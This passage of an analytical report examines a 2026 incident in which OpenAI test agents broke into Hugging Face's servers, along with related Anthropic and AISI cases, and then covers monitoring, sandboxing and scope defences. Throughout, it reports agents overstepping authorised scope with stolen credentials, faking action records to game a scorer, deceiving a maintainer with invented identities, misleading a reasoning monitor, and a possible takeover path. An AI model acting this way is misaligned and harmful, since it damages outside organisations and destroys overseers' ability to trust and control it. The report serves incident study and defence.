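These statutes apply to people, not language models, so the legal question would be what the people responsible for the agents intended and knew. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins says the law on hacking by AI is still unclear. He stresses that the offence is to "knowingly hack a website", and suggests that OpenAI might not have intended to attack Hugging Face specifically.

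The lack of a target would not settle the question under the UK statute. Whether anyone at OpenAI intended any unauthorised access would matter more, and no public evidence suggests that anyone did. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied its technical report, that an internal team had noticed disallowed internet access as early as late May. But knowing that some agents could reach the internet is very different from intending them to enter another company's servers.

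### What the July agents knew

Wijk and colleagues searched samples of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents understood they were doing something unintended. Agents often wrote that they understood this, and the researchers found none that thought the attack on Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then gave two reasons to continue: "task impossible, peers doing it".

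These samples are too small to show what share of the 700 attackers knew. But they make it unlikely that a mistake about scope explains the attack as a whole, unlike in the Opus 4.7 case.

Some agents seem to have treated one another as a source of permission. OpenAI describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent welcomed this as authorisation and went ahead, although the other agent had no more right to Hugging Face's servers than it did.

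A few agents refused to take part. One saw that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets and decided to stay out because it considered this malicious. OpenAI quotes two more that declined, one of which called the attack "clearly unethical". Other agents set narrower limits. One had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided not to do either because of the ethical risk, but it kept using the stolen credentials.

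The refusals show that the agents could recognise the problem and act on it, but according to Wijk and colleagues, ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct and found between three and six. None of them alerted anyone. Some thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it but didn't look for one.

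### Whom the agents tried to deceive

Many agents were willing to deceive, mostly to fool the scorer. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and an earlier count with looser criteria gave about 50%. At least 96 transcripts, roughly 7%, contain entries that agents faked. The investigators noticed only small, obvious tests among the faked entries, but they could not rule out subtler ones. In the cases they saw, agents that explained why they wanted to alter the records always wrote about the automated scorer and never about human readers.

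OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* agrees that there was little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers. It also claims that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors see. This claim is hard to reconcile with the faked entries, because the transcripts that contained them came from OpenAI. It could still be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from those transcripts.

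In a few cases, agents tried to deceive people. They gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they submitted to Hugging Face. One agent chose a stolen credential because its account looked well established, which made a dataset's owner more likely to approve the agent's request. Agents also reasoned very often about getting past automated security checks at both companies. These examples suggest that the agents did more than use access that had been left open, but each deception served the agent's next step. In the published reasoning, no agent expresses a wish to damage Hugging Face.

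AISI's test, in which a Mythos 5 agent invented identities to get malicious code into a public project, is a more serious case of deceiving a person. AISI regards the deception as a by-product of the agent trying to complete its challenge. That may well be right about where the behaviour came from, but the maintainer's false belief was a means to getting the code approved, not a side effect in Bratman's sense. The agent needed him to trust the invented people because he would not approve the code otherwise. If he would have approved it anyway, the agent could have stopped using the false identities.

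So the agent used deception as a means to an end. The answer to the second question is less certain, because AISI could not determine whether the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise. If it did, it intended to deceive but did not believe it was wronging anyone. On the third question, this case comes closer to an aim of harm than the Hugging Face intrusion does, because the plan depended on getting other people to accept or run malicious code. But the agent was still trying to solve its challenge.

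### How the developers and their critics read the evidence

OpenAI attributes the July intrusion to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the result an "outlier scenario" that needed several unusual conditions at once. This explanation has good support, since each pattern also appeared in milder forms during training, and the agents turned to riskier methods the longer they worked.

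The blog post also brings OpenAI closer to the outside investigators on motive. It describes many agents that had found the right flag but were still attacking Hugging Face days later because of what they believed about the scorer. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", or reasoning about how a test works to score higher, though here it gained the agents nothing.

Critics think that OpenAI's account is too mild, especially the word "outlier". They argue that the July conditions will recur, perhaps outside a test, because training and test sets will always contain some broken tasks, and developers want persistent agents and already sell systems in which agents work together. They add that a model which knows it is cheating has a fault that remains after its developer closes the loophole. OpenAI could reply that it accepts much of this, since it calls the incident a "warning shot" and is training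 its models to stop safely when a task is broken. Its evidence that the production harness and instructions greatly reduced the behaviour also suggests that the July conditions mattered, though it doesn't show that the underlying willingness had gone.

A harsher essay, *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, describes the intrusion as the first major felony committed by an AI. This is legally imprecise, because the statute is about people, and unauthorised access under subsection (a)(2) is a felony only in some circumstances, such as when the information is worth more than $5,000. The essay's account of the motive is milder than the investigators', because it assumes that the agents wanted a "cheat sheet" for their test.

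Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, sees the incident as a major warning sign. Speaking only for herself, she judges it far more severe than any earlier publicly documented misconduct by AI agents. Her argument doesn't depend on whether the agents wished anyone harm. She compares the incident with the typical reward hack of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or read an answer file. By July, more than a thousand agents were running long joint projects to undermine a scorer and cover their tracks.

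Cotra thinks that after another jump of that size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company. In late August 2026 she expected the most capable agents to be able to do this within about six months. She considers it plausible that such a presence could grow until the agents controlled the company and its future models. The July agents made little effort to hide from people, but in her view they easily could have if they had worried about human investigators instead of the scorer. A human investigator would read the same records that the agents learned to fake.

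An agent that cares only about its score would have no obvious reason to stay hidden in a company after it had passed. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic "reward-seeker" as a model that wants high reward on its current episode (the attempt it is working on). Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* contrasts such models and their close relatives with "classic schemers", which share a single aim that requires control over the world's resources. Separate reward-seekers generally have no common goal, and many would settle for little, which makes them easier to defend against.

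The July agents don't fit this description perfectly. They formed common goals, and some gave up their own chance to pass so that others could learn something. This makes Cotra's worry stronger than it would be if each agent had wanted only its own score. But the agents were working on a problem they all had, and they might have stopped cooperating once someone solved it. Redwood Research still expects reward-seekers to risk some of the same catastrophes early on, and thinks that vastly superhuman ones would pose an enormous risk of escaping human control.

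So Cotra and OpenAI can agree on what the agents wanted and still disagree about how much danger it implies. Her forecast depends on how quickly agents' methods and ambitions will grow, and one incident, even a large one, is weak evidence of that.

Anthropic argues that the models in its own four incidents pursued no goal of their own, because each one kept to its exercise, hid nothing and worked alone. This addresses whether the models had their own goal, but not the charge of recklessness, which Anthropic now accepts. The same argument would also fail for the other cases, because the July agents cooperated and faked records, and the agent in AISI's test edited its posts after someone challenged it. For those cases, the argument against a hostile goal has to depend on the purpose of the deception.

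### What would tell the explanations apart

Three explanations remain plausible enough to test. The agents may have wanted only to pass, they may have become loyal to the group, or some of them may have wanted to defeat the systems' owners. The explanations predict different behaviour once the task no longer rewards the intrusion:

| Situation | An agent that wants to pass | An agent loyal to the group | An agent hostile to the owner |
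|---|---|---|---|
| It learns that the flag it already has will pass | Submits the flag and stops | Tells the others, then stops | Continues, or keeps its access for later |
| Its own task has ended, but it can still act | Has no reason to continue | Continues while other agents need help | Continues |
| Human reviewers can see its actions but cannot change its score | Ignores them | Hides if they threaten the group | Hides from them or tries to mislead them |

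The evidence on the first situation is indirect. One of the main coordinators on the message board had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to its practice target. It seemed to lose interest in the attack after the agents it had sent to look found no connection. This fits an agent that wants to pass, but its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may instead have run out of budget. Wijk and colleagues found that when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, some noted the loss of access in their reasoning and decided to wait. One posted on the board that its credential no longer worked. A hostile agent might have retaliated or waited, so this behavior doesn't settle whether the agents were hostile.

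Some agents clearly went beyond their own tasks. One wrote that the group had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work, and others collected credentials and access because these might be useful to somebody. This behaviour fits loyalty to the group better than a simple desire to pass. The largest gap in the evidence about intent concerns the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, in which agents gained administrator control of a cluster of machines. No independent party has established what those agents were trying to do.

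The third situation hardly arose. OpenAI did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, and the agents had no contact with a human overseer. They therefore had little reason to think about people, so the rarity of deception aimed at humans is weaker evidence than it first appears. A better test would be to tell the agents that a person is about to review the run and that the review cannot affect their score.

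### Measuring reward-seeking

OpenAI has worked with Apollo Research on a way to measure one of these motives directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is difficult because a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. In a well-known example, developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin, but nobody could see the difference as long as the coin stayed there.

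A model that acts to get the scorer's approval raises the same problem, because it behaves exactly like an honest model whenever the scorer rewards honest work. To tell the two apart, the researchers change what the model believes the scorer rewards. They train it on artificial documents that describe the scorer as rewarding something that conflicts with what the user or developer wants. Then they count how often the model does what the scorer prefers and how often it does what the user or developer prefers.

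A simple measure of the result is the difference between two rates. Suppose the user's request stays the same, and a model writes short code in 70% of cases when it believes the scorer favors short code, but in 30% when it believes the scorer favors long code. The belief about the scorer then accounts for a difference of 40 percentage points. A model that responded only to the request would show no difference.

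Højmark and colleagues applied the method to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. On both coding tasks and tasks about safe behaviour, these versions often did what the scorer would reward rather than what users or developers wanted, and this tendency generally increased during the run. This is evidence against the general claim, which Turner defended in 2024, that training does not produce models that seek reward. However, the evidence comes from unfinished versions of an older model, and the experiments did not involve intrusions.

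The July intrusion didn't show what the agents would have done if they had known how the scorer worked, but this method could be used to study that question. Researchers could make one copy of a similar model believe that the scorer checks only the flag, and another believe that it also checks how the flag was obtained. If only the second copy attacked outside systems, its beliefs about the scorer would explain the attack. If both did, the researchers would have to look for another motive.

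### How far the agents' reasoning can be trusted

Most of the evidence about what the agents knew and why they acted comes from their chains of thought, which can hide a motive or suggest one that wasn't there. A model can act on a belief about the scorer without writing it down, and what it writes often doesn't match what it then does. Asking the model is no more reliable. Some o3 versions reasoned at such length about what a question was really testing that a reader could find support for almost any interpretation.

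The published reasoning from July is also a selection. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 passages, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 word for word, so they paraphrased others. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading for them, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was analysing. They warn that this may have made the agents' deceptions look more innocent than they were.

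The July reasoning is somewhat more believable because the agents showed no interest in altering their chains of thought, though they put great effort into altering the records of their actions. A scorer with the full transcript could have read both. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. An agent that expects no reader has less reason to invent a motive, so the agents' admissions that the attack was out of scope are probably sincere. This argument doesn't apply to a model that has learned to expect a reader, and each published report about chains of thought could teach future models to expect one.

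## Detecting and preventing these shortcuts

The owner of a compromised server usually cannot read the intruder's chain of thought. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Hugging Face had only the traces they left behind, and for about a week it did not know whose agents they were.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system of unknown origin. The company thought the agents might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or an openly available one. Its response was much the same as an attack by a criminal gang would have required: it closed the weaknesses the agents had exploited, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing passwords and keys, and reported the incident to law enforcement.

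Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security signals, and it noticed the intrusion when several of these signals fitted together, but that took time. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which covers the detailed timeline the company released on 27 July, several security layers had produced signals during the attack, but the company had not connected them or raised their severity as it should have. Much of the attack also took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

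Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, including 7,677 from 11 July, or more than five a minute. It first tried to analyse them with commercial language models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. The attacking agents had been running without such filters, so the filters hindered only the defenders. The company advises others to have a model ready that they can run themselves.

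After OpenAI disclosed its role, Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to cheat on a test by stealing its solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). That motive didn't make the stolen credentials any less dangerous. The agents took less than 13 hours to get from one server to several clusters, while OpenAI and the outside investigators still disagreed about the motive on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in. A defender therefore can't wait to establish intent before cutting off access.

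Preventing another intrusion depends on knowing why the agent broke in. For example, hiding a test's solutions would not stop an agent that mistook a real company for a practice target, or one that was obeying a malicious user.

### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had a chance to intervene two weeks before the break-in. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a systematic search for open services on the company's research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the search to an ExploitGym test, where agents were using the package store as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

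When the store failed a week later, OpenAI replaced it, but agents started a new message board the day after the tests resumed. Although the repair had removed particular flaws, the agents still had impossible tasks and could still reach each other through a shared service. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the messages mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the June alert as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

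The company connected its agents with the break-in only on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

Some victims never notice an intrusion. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact in July had detected Claude's activity. Anthropic had also missed it until it searched its records that month, although the earliest incident dated from April.

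### Why a true alert can look like a false one

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agents and 0.1% of the runs include a boundary crossing. A monitor flags 90% of those runs, but also 1% of the harmless ones. It then produces 90 true alerts and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of the alerts are real:

90 ÷ (90 + 999) ≈ 0.08.

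A reviewer would see about eleven false alarms for every real one, and many would involve agents listing files or testing connections as part of their work. After a few days, the reviewer might dismiss a real alert as another false alarm.

The share of real alerts depends heavily on how the developer uses the monitor and where:

| Situation, with 100,000 runs | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real |
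|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, with crossings in 0.1% of runs | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| Two independent monitors that must both flag a run | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| One monitor, with crossings in 10% of runs | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |

The second row shows why it helps to connect signals, as Hugging Face eventually did. However, the monitors then miss 19 of the 100 crossings instead of 10. The improvement would also be smaller if the same harmless behaviour tended to set off both monitors.

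In the third row, the monitor is no better than in the first, but crossings are more common. The 10% is an assumption, but blocked tasks make crossings more likely, so an alert from a test with many unsolved tasks deserves to be taken more seriously than the same alert from routine work. The alert of 27 June came from such a test. The responders traced it to its source and did not mistake it for a false alarm. But agents in a hacking test are expected to search networks, which may have made the activity look less serious than it was.

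Anthropic reports that its automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so those tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI's system now pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Reviewing all 1,089 alerts in the first row this way could take up to 545 hours, which is a good reason to reserve the rule for severe ones.

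### Tasks that can be solved and scored fairly

Repairing the task is the most direct way to remove an agent's incentive to cross a boundary. BenchJack, a system for auditing AI benchmarks, found 219 flaws in ten of them, and its developers also used it to help with repairs. Such flaws can let an agent pass without doing the work, so fixing them removes the reward for finding shortcuts and makes the scores more accurate.

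Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm before a test that a solution exists, and AISI is adding similar checks. For a programming task, a tester can run a known solution through the scorer. Hacking tests also need a working target. The target in the o1 test never started, and the target in one of Anthropic's tests shut down after 24 hours. A check beforehand would have caught only the first fault, so long tests also need checks while they run.

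Training tasks need the same attention, because the habits they reward can carry over into other work. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as loopholes and faulty set-ups. It put the flagged tasks back into use only after repairs.

Anthropic also tested what happens when a developer leaves such problems in place. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

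This result links cheating in training to intrusions more directly than the blackmail and sabotage experiments did. But the evidence still comes from simulations, and Anthropic deliberately concentrated the flawed environments, so it doesn't show how much damage a few of them would do in an ordinary training run. Anthropic believes its quality control prevented worse incidents, but its production models also differ from the test model in other ways.

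### A stated scope and a way to stop

Anthropic thinks a clearly stated scope would probably have kept its models off the internet in the incidents it disclosed in July. It now asks testers to list the permitted targets and actions, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access").

An instruction not to use the internet still applies if the sandbox fails, but a claim that there is no internet becomes false. An agent that still believes the claim may conclude that the websites it reaches are simulated.

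Stating the scope is easy, but some agents will still exceed it. In AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, adding one sentence about scope sharply reduced attacks but did not eliminate them. Claude Mythos 5 was much less likely to stop when the reminder about scope had come a few turns earlier than when it had just appeared. A single statement at the start of a 30-hour run may therefore not be enough.

Giving credit for reporting that a task can't be done makes stopping more attractive, as the choice model predicts, but it can also lead agents to give up on solvable tasks. If every such report earned 0.1, an agent that maximized only its score would give up whenever it estimated its chance of success at below 10%. A developer can limit this by giving credit only for reports that turn out to be correct. The stop command must also work. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight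 times, but the harness did not let it.

### Narrow credentials and network access

Technical limits remain necessary even with clear instructions and better training. When Anthropic simulated a hacking test with no permitted solution, its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, still took severely harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

Access limits work whatever the agent's motive. If OpenAI had given each agent its own read-only login to the package store, the agents could not have created the original message board. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work in early July, but agents then found another way to leave messages, so the service itself also needed stronger limits.

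Hugging Face had a similar weakness. According to noze, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over several clusters because the account was set up with too many rights. The same theft would have exposed much less if the account had had narrower rights.

Responders also have to revoke old access and remove whatever an intruder leaves behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator control.

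OpenAI now runs high-risk agents in virtual machines, which separate their code from the host computer, and puts two independent layers of network controls around them. If each layer failed in 1% of attempts, and the failures were independent, both would fail in 0.01% of attempts. But the failures may not be independent if a service can reach both the agent and the internet, because an agent that controls the service may get past both layers at once. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that agents can use.

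Anthropic asks outside testers to block the internet by default in hacking tests, to check the block before every test, and to keep the keys for its models outside the sandbox. Before the real test, the testers are also supposed to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox under close supervision, and to stop and report it if the model gets out. This gives the model permission to search for a way out while people can fix the weaknesses it finds.

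### Review while the agent is working

Even a strong sandbox can have an unknown flaw, so the remaining protection is detecting early when a model crosses its boundary. AISI had only its general security monitoring to catch the July activity. It is now introducing monitors that watch the test itself and can flag or block such actions as they happen.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what the agents had written. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they had not done so in June.

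Anthropic's new monitor can block an action before it takes effect, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic ran several kinds of monitor on records of its own incidents. The live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters that protect its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents. The check it uses for autonomous work in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three.

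Another type of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning after the run, missed the worst case. Mythos 5 had argued so persuasively that its environment was simulated that the monitor believed it and found no real harm. A monitor therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the list of permitted systems and a record of network traffic. Anthropic asks its outside testers to give their monitors the test's scope and to have them check network activity as well as the agent's reasoning.

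If the developer penalises whatever a monitor flags during training, the model may learn to evade the monitor rather than stop the behaviour. Anthropic says it modified its training monitor to avoid rewarding evasion.

### The effect of the production harness

In ExploitGym, OpenAI measured a drop of more than 99% with its production harness and instructions, which means that compromises of out-of-scope systems could become over 100 times rarer. OpenAI's technical report gives the result twice, once naming ChatGPT as the product and once naming Codex.

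The figure is preliminary and comes from the developer's own experiments on a single test. Testing all four combinations of the old and new harness and instructions would show which change mattered more. The phrase "can drop" could refer to a typical reduction or the largest that OpenAI observed.

A 100-fold reduction would still leave some risk in a test of July's size. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise attack an outside system, the reduction would cut the number of attackers from 1,000 to ten. If those ten could share credentials with the others, as the July agents did, they might be enough to start a large intrusion. The improved harness would therefore work best with limits on communication between agents.

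OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer on records from the July intrusion. The reviewer is a second model that, in Codex, checks actions that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

### Whether safe tests can be realistic

Strict limits can make a test of hacking ability less informative. Real attackers use the internet, and an agent without it may fail at a task it could do with access. A developer that underestimates its model might then release it with weak safeguards. AISI allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters for this reason.

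AISI still wants realistic tests, but it will now require a justification for internet access in each test instead of allowing it by default. It is building finer network controls into its practice networks, and says containment should not depend on the model complying with the limits. It acknowledges that it accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

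In July, Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh realism against risk. Its August rules allow some tests with internet access, but before testers run one on an unreleased model, Anthropic works with them to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope.

These replies answer much of the objection, because most of what makes a hacking test realistic is inside the practice network. Testers can copy websites and software packages into a sealed environment, and can leave the model's filters off there without exposing anyone else. But a copy will always lack something, and the more often agents train and work in very convincing sealed replicas of the internet, the more reason they have to believe that a real website is another replica. Anthropic's internal research model mistook the real thing for a replica in this way.

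Testers also need to know how a model behaves when its instructions are vague, because ordinary users will often give it vague ones. Adding a clear scope to every test would hide that behaviour. Testers can leave some instructions vague if the environment is sealed or if another model simulates the results of every action, as in AISI's test of Astra.

The new limits also slow research. OpenAI requires its strictest safeguards for all work involving Astra or hacking, and it kept a significant number of training runs and tests paused until it could move them to environments that met the new standard. Outsiders have little basis for judging whether these measures are enough, because the August review by METR and Redwood Research did not cover OpenAI's planned fixes (METR, 2026).
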